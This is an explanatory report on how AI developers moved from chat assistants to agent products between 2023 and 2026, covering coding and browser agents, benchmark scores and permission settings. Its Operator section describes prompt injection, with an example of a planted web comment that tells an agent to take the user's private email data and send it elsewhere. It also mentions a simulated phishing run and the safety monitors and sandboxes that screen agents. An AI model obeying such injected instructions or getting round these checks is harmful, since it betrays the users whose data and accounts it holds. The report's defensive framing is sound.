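# The industry shift from chat assistants to agent products, 2023 to 2026

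## What makes a product an agent rather than a chat assistant

A chat assistant is a program that replies in writing to a user's messages. OpenAI's ChatGPT, released in late 2022, made this kind of product familiar, and its rival Anthropic sells one called Claude. Both use a large language model, a system that has learned from large amounts of text how to continue a text. An agent uses the same kind of model, but the software around it gives the model tools to run commands, change files or click through websites in pursuit of a goal the user has set. Between 2023 and 2026, the leading developers, which had become known for chat assistants, put more and more of their effort into selling agents. The figures on how far users have taken up agents are not all consistent.

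The chat products of early 2023 were limited because, as OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* (2023) put it, a language model on its own can only "emit text". The text may contain good instructions, but something other than the model has to follow them, and in a chat assistant that was the user. Someone who asked for a spreadsheet formula pasted it into the sheet themselves, and someone who asked for an itinerary booked the hotel themselves.

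### The agent loop

In an agent, a program that engineers call a harness takes over some of the work that a chat assistant leaves to the user. It passes files and a list of tools to the model, carries out the actions the model requests and returns the results. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Other agents run on much the same cycle.

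The harness first assembles a prompt, the text that the model will read. The prompt contains the user's goal, standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and some facts about the surroundings, such as the folder in which the agent is working. The model responds with either a message to the user or a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format to do one thing, such as list the files in a folder. If the response is a tool call, the harness executes it, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the whole text back to the model, so the next response can depend on the result. This cycle repeats until the model produces a message without a tool call, and control then returns to the user.

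The model reads and writes text in this loop, just as it does in a chat, but a program executes some of that text as commands.

Bolin counts everything from the user's message to the agent's closing message as one turn, which can contain hundreds of tool calls. Anthropic's developer documentation counts each pass through the loop as a turn, so a job with three rounds of tool calls and a closing message is four turns by that count and one by Bolin's. Turn counts from different sources may therefore not be comparable. Anthropic's research on how people use its coding agent, Claude Code, uses the longer definition, which is more useful here because it covers the whole period during which the person doesn't need to do anything.

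A session is a connected series of turns on one piece of work. In Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, a new session starts without the history of earlier ones, and the user can close a session and resume it later. A session's length is limited because every message, tool call and result adds to the prompt, and each model has a context window, the maximum number of tokens it can handle at once. When a session nears that maximum, the harness replaces older material with a summary. Anthropic warns that instructions from early in the session can get lost.

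### One failing test, fixed twice

Programmers write tests, small programs that check whether other code does what it should. Suppose three tests fail for an application's login code.

With a chat assistant, the programmer runs the tests, copies the error messages into the chat, then the file with the login code, then the file with the tests, and types a request for a fix. The programmer then pastes the corrected code into the file and runs the tests again. That makes seven actions if the first answer works. Each further attempt takes three more, because the programmer has to copy the new error into the chat, paste the new code into the file and rerun the tests. The programmer also has to know which two files to copy, which can be the harder part in a large project.

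Anthropic works through the same repair in its documentation, starting from the programmer's only input, the one-line prompt "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts". Claude first asks to run the tests, and the harness runs them and returns three failures. Claude uses two more tool calls to read the login code and the tests, a fourth to edit the code, and a fifth to run the tests again. All three now pass, and Claude reports the fix in a sentence.

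The permission settings determine whether the programmer has to do more than type the one-line prompt. In Claude Code's manual mode, the agent needs approval before it edits a file or runs a command, so this repair would require three approvals after the prompt. In automatic mode, the default for interactive sessions in recent versions, a second model screens most actions and blocks risky ones. The programmer approves nothing but can still interrupt at any point.

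So seven actions shrink to four or to one. Neither count includes judging whether the fix is good, which the user still has to do. If anything, this is harder for someone who delegated the work, because code can pass its tests and still be wrong, and someone who pasted it in by hand at least had the code on the screen.

### The attempts of 2023

The parts of the loop were on the market by mid-2023. That March, OpenAI began to offer plugins, which connected ChatGPT to outside services. Twelve companies, including the travel agency Expedia and the grocery service Instacart, built the first ones, and OpenAI added two of its own. One was a browser that could fetch web pages but not submit forms. The other, the code interpreter, ran Python programs in a closed environment without internet access. OpenAI said it limited both tools for safety.

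In June 2023, OpenAI released function calling for developers rather than for ChatGPT users. A developer could describe a function to the model, such as one that sends an email, and the model would respond when appropriate with the recipient and text in a form that software could read (OpenAI, *Function calling and other API updates*, 2023). The developer's own code then ran the function and returned the result to the model, as Willison (2023) noted. Tool calls in the present agent loop work the same way. OpenAI advised developers to ask users for confirmation before any action with real consequences, such as a purchase.

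AutoGPT went furthest. Toran Bruce Richards, the founder of a small games and software company, released it on March 30, 2023, a week after the plugins. According to IBM's *What is AutoGPT?*, it took a goal from the user, split it into subtasks and worked through them on OpenAI's models without further prompting. It drew enormous attention, but developers who tried it were less pleased. Chatterjee reported in *You Shouldn’t Get on the AutoGPT Hype Train Yet. Here's Why* that it often got stuck in loops and ran for long periods without producing a result.

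The best measurement of these systems' progress is *GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023), a set of 466 questions that are easy for people but take several steps to answer. One question is how many patients were enrolled in a particular clinical trial, which a person can find on a government website in a few minutes. The questions are sorted into three levels, roughly by the number of steps and tools a person needed. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

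| System | Level 1 (up to about 5 steps) | Level 2 (about 5 to 10 steps) | Level 3 (longer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 9.1 | 2.6 | 0 |
| GPT-4 with plugins | 30.3 | 9.7 | 0 |
| AutoGPT, running on GPT-4 | 14.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| People | 93.9 | 91.8 | 87.3 |

Tools clearly helped, but GPT-4 did best when the researchers picked the plugins by hand for each question, which inflates that result. AutoGPT, which chose its own tools, did worse at level 2 than GPT-4 with no tools. It was also slower, taking about 8 minutes for a level 1 question and 12 for level 2, while GPT-4 with plugins took well under a minute.

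Scores collapsed as tasks took more steps, partly because errors compound. If an agent gets each step right 90% of the time, and one mistake ruins the result, it will finish five steps about 59% of the time and ten steps about 35% of the time. Real agents can notice a mistake and go back, so this calculation is only a rough guide, but the agents of 2023 were poor at catching and fixing their mistakes. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) built four agents on GPT-4 and an early version of Claude and gave them 12 tasks, from finding a password in a set of files to retraining a language model. The agents often made sensible plans and carried out many single steps, yet they completed only the easiest tasks. In one run, a simulated phishing attack on a volunteer, an agent took more than a hundred actions. Near the start it researched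 the wrong person, someone with the same name as the volunteer, and it then based its email on that research.

Memory was also short. The longer-context version of GPT-3.5 that OpenAI released in June 2023 held about 20 pages of text, and the standard version held a quarter of that. A few web pages and error logs will fill that space. In the agents that Kinniment and colleagues tested, the harness dropped the earliest actions when the history grew too long.

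Yang, Yue and He (2023), however, found in *Auto-GPT for Online Decision Making* that an AutoGPT-style agent running on GPT-4 beat models trained specifically for a set of simulated decision tasks. The loop was evidently sound, at least in closed settings, and it has hardly changed since. The cycle that Kinniment and colleagues describe for their 2023 agents matches, step for step, the one that Bolin describes for Codex in 2026. Most of the later improvement seems to have come from the models. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) ran 14 models on the GAIA questions, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 answered 64.8% of the 165 public ones correctly. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 50.3% in one harness and 49.7% in another, so the choice of harness barely mattered for that model. These scores are not cleanly comparable with those from 2023, because the answers to the public questions had been online since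 the benchmark appeared and may have entered training data.

Plugins did not last long enough to benefit. Gizmodo reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said in an interview that plugins lacked product-market fit, meaning too few people wanted them in that form. Users could not start new conversations with plugins after March 19, 2024, according to *Plugin Store and New Chats With Plugins*, a notice on OpenAI's developer forum, and existing ones ended three weeks later.

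### A matter of degree

There is no agreed definition of an agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) acknowledges this and defines an agent as an AI system equipped with tools that allow it to take actions. This definition is useful because a company can apply it to its own records of tool calls. But it is broad enough to include the 2023 version of ChatGPT with its code interpreter, which hardly anyone called an agent at the time. The programmer Simon Willison's definition, which Anthropic quotes with approval, is slightly narrower because it requires a system that runs tools "in a loop to achieve a goal". It still covers both a system that runs the loop once and one that runs it three hundred times.

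OpenAI's figures show that the line between agents and chat assistants is blurred in practice. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI staff and academics, several of whom work for the company, treats Codex as the agentic product and ChatGPT as the conversational one. In the week before June 11, 2026, 60.3% of Codex turns and 21.9% of ChatGPT turns called on at least one external tool, so about two in five turns in the agent involved no tool. ChatGPT has many times more users than Codex, so quite possibly most of the turns with tools took place in ChatGPT.

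Johnston and colleagues rightly call tool use an imperfect proxy for agency. A turn in which ChatGPT looks up the weather counts the same as one in which Codex spends an hour rebuilding a program. The measure records only whether a tool was used, not how many steps followed, what they changed or whether anyone was watching.

How independently a product works depends as much on its settings and its user as on the product itself, so its name is a poor guide to how much work a person has handed over. Anthropic treats autonomy, the degree to which an agent works without human direction, as the combined result of the model, the user's supervision and the product's design. How the work starts also varies. Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, a guide for Claude Code users, describes a basic loop that begins when a person sends a prompt, as well as loops that continue until they meet a goal and loops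 that start without a new prompt.

Each kind of evidence covers a different part of the shift. Launch records show when companies released products, and company figures on users and revenue give a rough idea of how many people adopted them and what they paid. Classified conversation logs, especially those in the Anthropic Economic Index, show whether people hand a task over (automation) or work on it with the AI (augmentation). Records of agent sessions show how long agents run and how often people step in, but they exist mainly for the companies' own products. Anthropic, for example, cannot reliably group the separate requests from its business customers' agents into sessions, so it counts individual tool calls instead. Public code shows what agents contribute to software that anyone can inspect. Surveys include people whom no single company's logs cover, and can record what those people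 say has changed in their work.

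## From code completion to coding agents

AI tools for programmers started with completion, in which the software guesses the next piece of code as someone types. GitHub (2021), the Microsoft-owned site where programmers store and share code, opened a technical preview of GitHub Copilot on June 29, 2021. Copilot used the code already in the file to suggest whole lines or functions, which the programmer could accept or ignore. A year later it went on general sale as an extension for popular code editors. It cost $10 a month, according to Visual Studio Magazine's *GitHub Copilot 'AI Pair Programmer' Now Generally Available at $10/Month* (2022).

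The original Copilot ran on OpenAI's Codex, a 2021 language model that translated descriptions in ordinary language into code. Visual Studio Magazine's *The Return of Codex AI* (2025) explains that this model shares only its name and maker with the agent OpenAI launched in 2025. The 2025 Codex is a product built around newer models, with a harness and tools, and all usage figures for Codex from 2025 onward refer to it.

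GitHub began a limited beta test of Copilot Chat, a chat assistant inside the code editor, in July 2023 and opened it to all individual developers in September, according to Neowin's *GitHub Copilot Chat is now generally available for developers and organizations* (2023). GitHub released it to every Copilot subscriber on December 29 at no extra cost (GitHub, 2023). Programmers could now ask why a function failed without leaving the editor, but they still had to act on the answer themselves.

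### The first coding agents

A coding agent reads, changes, runs and tests code itself. The first to attract wide attention was Devin, which the start-up Cognition announced in March 2024 as "the first AI software engineer". Devin had its own command line, code editor and browser. Cognition initially gave access only to selected users, but in April researchers at Princeton released SWE-agent, a coding agent that anyone could download and modify.

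Both teams tested their agents on SWE-bench, a benchmark that researchers from Princeton and the University of Chicago had published in October 2023. It consists of 2,294 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The system receives the project's code and a written report of the problem, and must write a change that fixes it. The project's tests, which the system doesn't see, determine whether the change works. The best model in the original study, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the problems. It had no tools, so a search program chose which files it saw, and it wrote the change in a single response.

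Devin solved 13.9% of a random quarter of the problems, and SWE-agent, running on GPT-4 Turbo, solved 12.5% of the full set. The Princeton team put much of its effort into SWE-agent's harness, which showed the model about a hundred lines of a file at a time and rejected edits that broke the file's syntax. The same model solved noticeably fewer problems when it had only an ordinary command line. The harness mattered a good deal here, but it barely affected GPT-4.1's score on the GAIA questions a year later. Weaker models may have needed more help.

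### The launches of 2025 and 2026

The large developers followed within about a year.

| Date | Launch |
|---|---|
| December 2024 | Jules (Google), early version |
| February 24, 2025 | Claude Code (Anthropic), research preview |
| April 2025 | Codex (OpenAI), command-line tool |
| May 16, 2025 | Codex, cloud agent |
| May 19, 2025 | Copilot coding agent (GitHub) |
| May 20, 2025 | Jules, public beta |
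| May 22, 2025 | Claude Code, general release |
| November 18, 2025 | Antigravity (Google), public preview |
| February 2, 2026 | Codex, desktop app |
| May 2026 | Antigravity 2.0, desktop app and command-line tool |

Four companies launched or widened access to a coding agent within one week in May 2025. Willison (2025) wrote in *Jules*, on the day GitHub announced its own agent, that it "seems like everyone is rolling out" such tools.

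The user's role also changed. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* introduced Claude Code as a collaborator that kept the developer "in the loop at every step". It could search and edit code, run tests and submit changes to GitHub. In early testing, it completed some tasks in one pass that would normally take more than 45 minutes by hand, though Anthropic did not disclose how many tasks it tried. Three months later, *Build with Jules, your asynchronous coding agent* (Korevec, 2025) described Google's agent as working in the background while the user does something else.

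By the end of 2025, the companies were designing products for running several agents at once. Google (2025) described Antigravity as having an editor for hands-on work and a separate screen for starting and watching multiple agents. OpenAI's *Introducing the Codex app* (2026) calls the desktop app a "command center for agents" and argues that the main difficulty has moved from what agents can do to how people direct and supervise them.

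OpenAI's main demonstration of the app was a racing game with eight tracks, which Codex built using more than 7 million tokens and "just one initial user prompt". After that first prompt, Codex received others, drawn at random from a list of ten, telling it to keep working. One told it to play the game, find missing features and add them. The demonstration shows that an agent can make progress on a large project without specific human guidance, though Codex did not decide for itself to keep going.

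Launches are weak evidence of use. Companies choose what to call a launch, and Jules alone had three: the early version, the public beta and its exit from beta on August 6, 2025 (Willison, 2025). Products can also disappear quickly. Google's earlier command-line agent, Gemini CLI, had more than 100,000 stars on GitHub, where a star is roughly a bookmark. But *An important update* (Lyalin and Mullen, 2026) announced that it would stop working for individual users on June 18, 2026, about a year after its release, in favour of Antigravity's version. Business customers could keep it.

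Most importantly, a product's launch does not show what people did with it. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* puts the real start of the shift at the beginning of 2026, more than seven months after the week of launches in May 2025. Johnston and colleagues found that even in June 2026, fewer than 1% of the individual users active on ChatGPT or Codex had used Codex in the previous four weeks.

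### Scores on SWE-bench

Test scores help explain why companies thought agents were ready to sell. In August 2024, OpenAI and the creators of SWE-bench released SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems that programmers had checked for clear descriptions and fair tests. It soon became the standard measure of coding agents, whose developers reported their own scores.

| Date | System | Version of the test | Solved (%) |
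|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Claude 2, no tools | Full | 2.0 |
| March 2024 | Devin | Random quarter of full | 13.9 |
| April 2024 | SWE-agent with GPT-4 Turbo | Full | 12.5 |
| October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Verified | 49.0 |
| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Verified | 62.3 |
| May 2025 | codex-1, the first model in cloud Codex | Verified, 477 problems | 72.1 |
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Verified | 72.5 |
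| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Verified | 80.9 |

Part of the jump during 2024 came from switching to a test from which checkers had removed vague or impossible problems. The companies also used different harnesses, and OpenAI left out 23 problems that would not run on its systems, so small gaps such as the one between codex-1 and Opus 4 mean little. These differences are far too small to explain the overall rise.

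SWE-bench Verified has since lost most of its value for comparing the best models. OpenAI stopped reporting it in February 2026, after finding that some of its tests rejected correct solutions and that models had seen some of the answers in training. It recommended Scale AI's SWE-bench Pro, a harder test that requires longer code changes and covers more varied projects. The best models solved about 23% of the public problems when SWE-bench Pro was released in September 2025, and OpenAI reported 56.8% for GPT-5.3-Codex five months later. Both results predate the current generation of models, so they mainly show how fast a new test can go out of date.

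### How an agent makes a change

OpenAI demonstrated Codex on a bug report that is also in SWE-bench and is a good example of the work involved. The bug was in astropy, a Python library for astronomers. One of its functions reports which inputs of a mathematical model affect which outputs, and it returned wrong results when one combined model was nested inside another.

The agent's first job is to find the relevant code. A large project won't fit in the context window, so the agent usually can't read everything and instead searches, much as a programmer would. Bolin explains that Codex has a general tool for running commands, so the model can list folders, search all the files for the name of the faulty function and open the file that defines it. Many projects also contain a file of instructions for agents, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, that describes how the code is organised and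 lists the commands that run the tests. For a long search, Claude Code can start a second agent, called a subagent, with its own context window. The subagent returns only a summary of what it found, which leaves more room in the main agent's context window.

The agent then edits the code. In the astropy case, the maintainers' fix changed one line, which had filled part of a table with ones instead of copying in the values for the inner model. Finding that line is most of the work. Anthropic says Claude Code saves a copy of each file before changing it so the user can undo the edit.

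The agent then runs the tests and, if any fail, revises the change or looks for the cause elsewhere. OpenAI trained codex-1 to do this on real coding tasks using reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behavior earns a high score. OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025) reports that the model learned to run tests repeatedly until they passed.

At the end, the agent produces a diff, a list of the lines it removed and added. On GitHub this is usually submitted as a pull request, a proposal that someone can discuss, reject or merge into the project. Cloud Codex attaches excerpts from its command log and test results so that a reviewer can check what it did. Antigravity's agents can add screenshots and recordings of the browser, which are quicker to look through than a list of tool calls.

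Coding agents can still produce poor results. Willison tried Jules from his phone by pasting in a discussion of a problem from one of his projects, with no further instructions. Jules produced a pull request, but its tests did not pass, and he found it hard to judge the work on a phone. OpenAI said in its Codex launch post that users must still review all agent-written code before using it.

### Editor, command line and cloud

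Coding agents come in three main forms, and most of the large products now offer all of them.

| Form | Where the agent works | Examples | How the user follows the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editor | On the user's computer, in the program where they write code | Antigravity's editor; extensions for Codex and Claude Code | Sees changes in the open files |
| Command line | On the user's computer, in a text window | Claude Code; Codex CLI; Antigravity CLI | Reads a running log and can interrupt |
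| Cloud | On the provider's servers, with a copy of the project | Cloud Codex; Jules; Copilot coding agent | Checks in, or waits for the finished change |

The loop is the same in each interface. According to Anthropic's documentation, the interface changes only where the code runs and how the user interacts with Claude. The Codex products also share one harness.

An editor suits someone who wants to write some of the code themselves. The command line gives an agent direct access to the programs installed on the computer, including those the project needs to run. The cloud makes delegation easier, because agents don't tie up the user's machine and several can work in parallel on separate copies of the project. But it also makes correction harder. At launch, a task in cloud Codex took 1 to 30 minutes, and the user could not redirect the agent while it worked. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI Codex*,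 put the usual wait at 8 to 10 minutes. For a small fix, that is slower than working with an agent in the editor, as OpenAI acknowledged.

The desktop apps of 2026 blur these categories. The Codex app runs agents on the user's own computer but gives each an isolated copy of the code, so two agents can work on the same project without overwriting each other's changes.

### Permission settings

An agent on a programmer's computer could delete files or send private data elsewhere. The products limit this risk by restricting what the agent can do and requiring approval for certain actions.

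OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes two separate settings in Codex. The sandbox mode determines which files and connections the agent's commands can reach, and the operating system enforces it. The approval policy determines when the agent has to stop and ask. Under the usual settings, Codex can read files, make edits and run commands in the project folder without asking, but it needs approval to change files elsewhere or use the network. If the folder has no version control, which records earlier versions of the code, Codex recommends read-only access instead.

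Because the two settings are separate, an agent that never asks for approval may still be tightly restricted. Codex can run in read-only mode with approvals switched off, where it can read the project but do little else. Another setting, which OpenAI does not recommend, removes both the sandbox and the approvals. The number of people who switch off approvals is therefore only a partial measure of how much freedom their agents have.

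Claude Code organises its settings as a list of modes, which Anthropic's *Permission modes* sets out. Besides the manual and automatic modes, there are three main ones:

- Accept edits lets Claude change files in the project folder, and move or delete them, but Claude still asks before running most other commands.
- Plan has Claude study the code and propose changes, and normally blocks edits until the user approves the plan.
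- Bypass permissions skips nearly all checks.

In automatic mode, the second model looks for actions that go beyond the user's request, involve unfamiliar outside systems or seem to result from hostile instructions in something Claude has read. By default it blocks commands that download code and immediately run it. Codex has a similar option, but its reviewer checks only actions that would otherwise need the user's approval, while Claude Code's checks most actions. A sandbox is more predictable because it doesn't depend on a model's judgement, but it can't stop a bad edit inside the project folder. Anthropic warns that automatic mode "does not guarantee safety", and users can combine it with a sandbox.

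The defaults have moved towards fewer interruptions. Claude Code first started in manual mode. Anthropic then made automatic mode the default for interactive sessions on most of its subscription plans, and later on all of them. A user who never changes the settings therefore hands over more decisions now than in 2025, so a rise in unsupervised actions doesn't necessarily mean that people have become more trusting.

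Cloud agents rely mainly on isolation. Cloud Codex works in a container, a closed environment on OpenAI's servers, and can't reach the user's computer. At launch it had no internet access while it worked, but OpenAI began letting users enable access on June 3, 2025. The system makes passwords and other secrets available while it prepares the container, then removes them before the agent starts.

### Why code came first

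Programming suited agents partly because much of it can be checked with tests, unlike work such as writing a business plan. Johnston and colleagues describe software as a field in which AI output is useful, economically important and "comparatively easy to verify". A test gives a clear result within seconds or minutes, so the agent can correct itself without waiting for a person. Anthropic's *Getting started with loops* says more generally that the more quantitative the checks are, the easier it is for Claude to verify its own work.

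Checkable results also help developers train the models, because automatic tests can score attempts that people would otherwise have to grade. But tests rarely measure whether code is easy to maintain. OpenAI's engineers mostly gave the first version of Codex repetitive, well-defined jobs such as renaming things and writing tests, and the company advised customers to assign similarly narrow tasks.

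Programming also suited language models because code, error messages and the commands that run programs are all text, which a harness could pass to a model without interpreting a screen. Programmers had also long used version control, which makes most mistakes in the code easy to reverse. Neither version control nor Claude Code's own undo feature reverses actions outside the project, such as deleting records from a live database.

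Finally, developers could install the tools themselves. Copilot was an editor extension, the first Codex tool was a free download that ran in a terminal, and Jules was free during its public beta. A programmer could try one on an existing project in an afternoon, without waiting for an employer to connect it to company systems. The AI companies also employed many programmers who could use early versions every day. Anthropic described Claude Code as "indispensable" to its own team before most outsiders had access, and said it was releasing the preview to learn how developers used Claude for coding.

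No study has separated these causes. The agents probably became good mainly because code can be checked, though easy installation probably did more to get people using them. The companies also saw uses for the agents beyond programming. OpenAI justifies extending Codex to other kinds of work by arguing that "everything is controlled by code", so an agent that can write and run programs can, in principle, operate much of what a computer does.

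## Agents that operate computers and browsers

A coding agent can use any program that accepts typed commands. But much everyday computer work happens on websites and in applications designed for a person with a mouse, and many of these have no API (an interface that lets other programs send them requests). A computer-use agent can operate them by reading screenshots and controlling the mouse and keyboard. A browser agent works only on websites, inside a browser.

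Anthropic released an early version, called computer use, in October 2024. It was available only through Anthropic's API, so developers had to build their own products around it. According to Platformer's hands-on review, *OpenAI launches its agent*, most agents of this kind were still only for developers when OpenAI released Operator on January 23, 2025. Operator was open to US subscribers on the $200-a-month ChatGPT Pro plan. It had its own browser, separate from the user's, and could work on several tasks at once. *Introducing Operator* (OpenAI, 2025) suggested uses such as filling in forms and ordering groceries, and named DoorDash, Instacart, OpenTable and Uber among the companies OpenAI was working with.

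### How Operator worked

Operator ran on a model called Computer-Using Agent, or CUA, which combined the ability of OpenAI's GPT-4o to interpret images with reasoning that OpenAI had strengthened through reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) describes a version of the agent loop in which the tools are a virtual mouse and keyboard:

1. The harness takes a screenshot and adds it to the model's context.
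2. The model reasons in writing about what to do next, taking into account the current screenshot and the earlier screenshots and actions.
3. The model requests an action, such as a click, a scroll or some typing, and the harness performs it.
4. The harness takes a new screenshot, and the cycle repeats until the model judges that the task is finished or that it needs the user.

CUA received a screenshot rather than text and error messages, and had to infer from it whether its last click had worked.

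OpenAI's launch demonstration included a restaurant reservation through OpenTable. Suppose a user asks for a table for four at a particular restaurant at 7 p.m. on Friday. The first screenshot shows the OpenTable home page, and the model requests a click on the search box. The second shows the cursor in the box, so the model types the restaurant's name. The model then clicks on a match in the list of results and sets the date, time and party size, checking a new screenshot after each change. If the restaurant has a table at 7:30 but not at 7, the model has to choose between booking it and checking with the user.

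If the site requires an account, Operator asks the user to take over the browser and log in. It takes no screenshots while the user is in control, so the model doesn't see the password. The user then hands the browser back, and the next screenshot shows a summary of the reservation with a button to confirm it. Operator should ask for approval before clicking that button. A simple reservation can take a dozen or so passes through the loop and require the user twice, once to log in and once to approve the booking.

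Operator also handed control to the user when it needed payment details, when it met a CAPTCHA (a puzzle websites use to keep out automated visitors), and when it got stuck. The user could take control at any time. On email and financial sites, Operator required the user to watch it work. OpenAI trained it to refuse some tasks, including bank transactions and decisions about job applications.

### Scores at launch

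OpenAI tested CUA on three benchmarks. OSWorld covers whole operating systems, including Windows and macOS. In one task, the agent must download lecture slides from a course website into a particular folder without changing the file names. WebArena uses imitation websites, such as an online shop and a discussion forum, that run offline on the tester's machines. WebVoyager uses live sites such as Amazon and Google Maps. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed. "Screen-based" means agents that, like CUA, use only the screen, mouse and keyboard.

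| Benchmark | CUA | Previous best, screen-based | Previous best, specialised web agents | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 38.1 | 22.0 | – | 72.4 |
| WebArena | 58.1 | 36.2 | 57.1 | 78.2 |
| WebVoyager | 87.0 | 56.0 | 87.0 | – |

OpenAI described these results as a new state of the art, which is generous for the last two rows. CUA beat the best specialised web agent by one point on WebArena and only tied with it on WebVoyager, where most tasks are fairly simple. The main advance was that a single general method matched specialised agents on websites and could also operate a desktop.

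Platformer was impressed by the pace of improvement, since Anthropic's agent had scored 14.9% on OSWorld three months earlier. That comparison somewhat overstates the gain, because Anthropic's model had reached 22.0% when allowed more steps, and OpenAI found that CUA's score also rose with more steps.

OpenAI also published a small set of trials in Operator itself, most with ten attempts per task. Operator added a shopping list to the to-do app Todoist all ten times, but found a suitable townhouse on the property site Redfin three times and formatted a short text in an unfamiliar web editor four times. When searching for a London concert hall with 150 seats, it succeeded eight times if the prompt gave an exact finishing time and told it to look in the site's filters, and three times without those hints. Ten attempts is a small sample, but Operator saves users little work if they have to know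 where the filters are.

### What held the early products back

Operator was slow. Platformer's reviewer spent 15 minutes using it to put six bananas, a pack of seltzer and some raspberries in an Instacart basket. It took five minutes to find the price of an Uber to the airport, which he could do on his phone in about ten seconds. It listed walking tours in London in a minute, but the free version of ChatGPT produced a good list faster.

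Mistakes made the slowness worse. Operator began the grocery order by searching for milk in Des Moines, Iowa, without asking where the reviewer lived. When he told it to use his local shop in San Francisco, it tried to enter the shop's address as the delivery address. Websites may have no equivalent of a failing software test to reveal an early error of this kind. OpenAI acknowledged that CUA was imprecise at editing text and resorted to trial and error on interfaces it had rarely seen in training.

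Logging in took much of the time. Operator's browser was not signed in to anything and lacked the saved addresses and preferences that make a person's own browser quick to use. To get the Uber price, the reviewer had to pass on his email address, phone number and then a code that Uber texted him. One advantage of the separate browser was that Operator held none of his stored passwords or card numbers.

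Dan Shipper, another early tester whom Platformer cites, found that Operator often couldn't open sites that had blocked OpenAI, including YouTube, Reddit and Figma. A better model would not have helped, because the websites controlled access.

The hardest problem was probably prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in a web page for an agent to follow. The model receives both the user's request and the page's contents as input, and may mistake one for the other. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, a help page for Operator's successor, gives the example of an agent that is looking for a restaurant and finds a comment telling it to fetch private information from the user's email and send it elsewhere. In an early internal test, CUA recognised all but one of the injections, though OpenAI did not say how many there were. Operator also had a second model that watched for suspicious content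 and could pause the task.

An agent signed in to the user's accounts is far more useful, but it can also do far more damage if a malicious page misleads it through prompt injection.

### ChatGPT agent and the AI browsers

On July 17, 2025, OpenAI merged Operator into ChatGPT as ChatGPT agent. Besides using a browser, the new product could do research across many websites, read the user's files and email, and edit spreadsheets. It was available immediately on the Pro, Plus and Team plans, according to the release notes in OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* (2025), so the minimum price fell from $200 a month to $20.

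*ChatGPT Agent reportedly lost 75% of its users*, an article in The Decoder, reports second-hand figures from The Information. They show that the agent peaked at four million weekly active paying users, about 11% of all paying subscribers at the time, and fell below one million within months. Some users didn't know what the agent was for, others didn't know it existed, and its speed, reliability and security also put people off. Some of the decline was to be expected, because a peak at launch always includes people who are merely curious. OpenAI also limited Plus subscribers to 40 requests a month, which probably made it harder to form a habit. Even so, a 75% loss is hard to explain by curiosity and the request limit alone.

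Several companies tried putting agents in people's everyday browsers, where the agents could use existing logins. Perplexity, an AI search company, released a browser called Comet. OpenAI followed in October 2025 with ChatGPT Atlas, whose agent mode could browse websites and use word processors. Forrester's *Don't Call It A Browser War* pointed to a commercial motive, since owning the browser lets OpenAI see what users do outside ChatGPT. Anthropic made Claude in Chrome, an extension for Google's browser, instead of building its own.

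Project Mariner, which Google showed at its I/O conference in 2025, was an experimental agent that navigated Chrome from screenshots. Google also sold the underlying capability to developers, first as a separate model (Google, *Introducing the Gemini 2.5 Computer Use model*, 2025). In January 2026 it added a feature called auto browse to Chrome, which can, for example, open airline and hotel sites and compare prices for a family trip (Bloomberg, *Google Chrome’s AI Agent Can Now Browse Web on Behalf of Users*, 2026).

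Few of the separate products survived.

| Product | Launch | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Computer use (Anthropic) | October 2024 | Still part of Anthropic's API in September 2026 |
| Operator (OpenAI) | January 2025 | Merged into ChatGPT agent in July 2025 |
| Project Mariner (Google) | Shown at I/O 2025 | Shut down on May 4, 2026 |
| ChatGPT agent (OpenAI) | July 2025 | Withdrawn in favour of ChatGPT Work |
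| Gemini 2.5 Computer Use (Google) | October 2025 | Capability built into Gemini 3.5 Flash in June 2026 |
| ChatGPT Atlas (OpenAI) | October 2025 | Closure set for August 9, 2026 |

In most of these cases the company kept the technology and dropped the product. Digital Trends' *Google pulls the plug on Project Mariner* (2026) reported that Mariner's technology was going into the Gemini API and Gemini Agent. Quiros (2026), in *Introducing computer use in Gemini 3.5 Flash*, presented computer use as one of several built-in tools, along with search and maps. OpenAI moved Atlas's capabilities into the ChatGPT desktop app and a Chrome extension. The Next Web's *OpenAI is killing its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (2026) called this a reshuffle, part of an effort to cut side projects and catch up with Anthropic. ChatGPT Work, a general-purpose agent for longer tasks, now decides when a job needs a browser.

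This arrangement addresses the complaint that people didn't know what ChatGPT agent was for, because users no longer have to choose a browser agent. It also makes browser-agent use harder to measure. Weekly user counts for Operator and ChatGPT agent covered people who had chosen a browser agent, but someone who asks ChatGPT Work to get a quote from a plumber may not know whether it opened a browser.

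### Scores in late 2026

Agents have overtaken people on the original kind of OSWorld task. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* reproduces the official results for a revised version of the benchmark. In August 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, working only from the screen, completed 86.0% of the tasks, and the best system of any type completed 90.2%. People completed 72.4% of the tasks in the original version.

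OSWorld tasks took agents fewer than 30 steps on average, which is short compared with most office work. XLANG Lab at the University of Hong Kong therefore built OSWorld 2.0, with 108 tasks that take an agent more than 250 steps on average. According to Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0*, a skilled person needs a median of about 1.6 hours per task. The benchmark's stricter score is the percentage of tasks the agent completes in full. Its partial score gives credit for each of a task's roughly 27 checkpoints.

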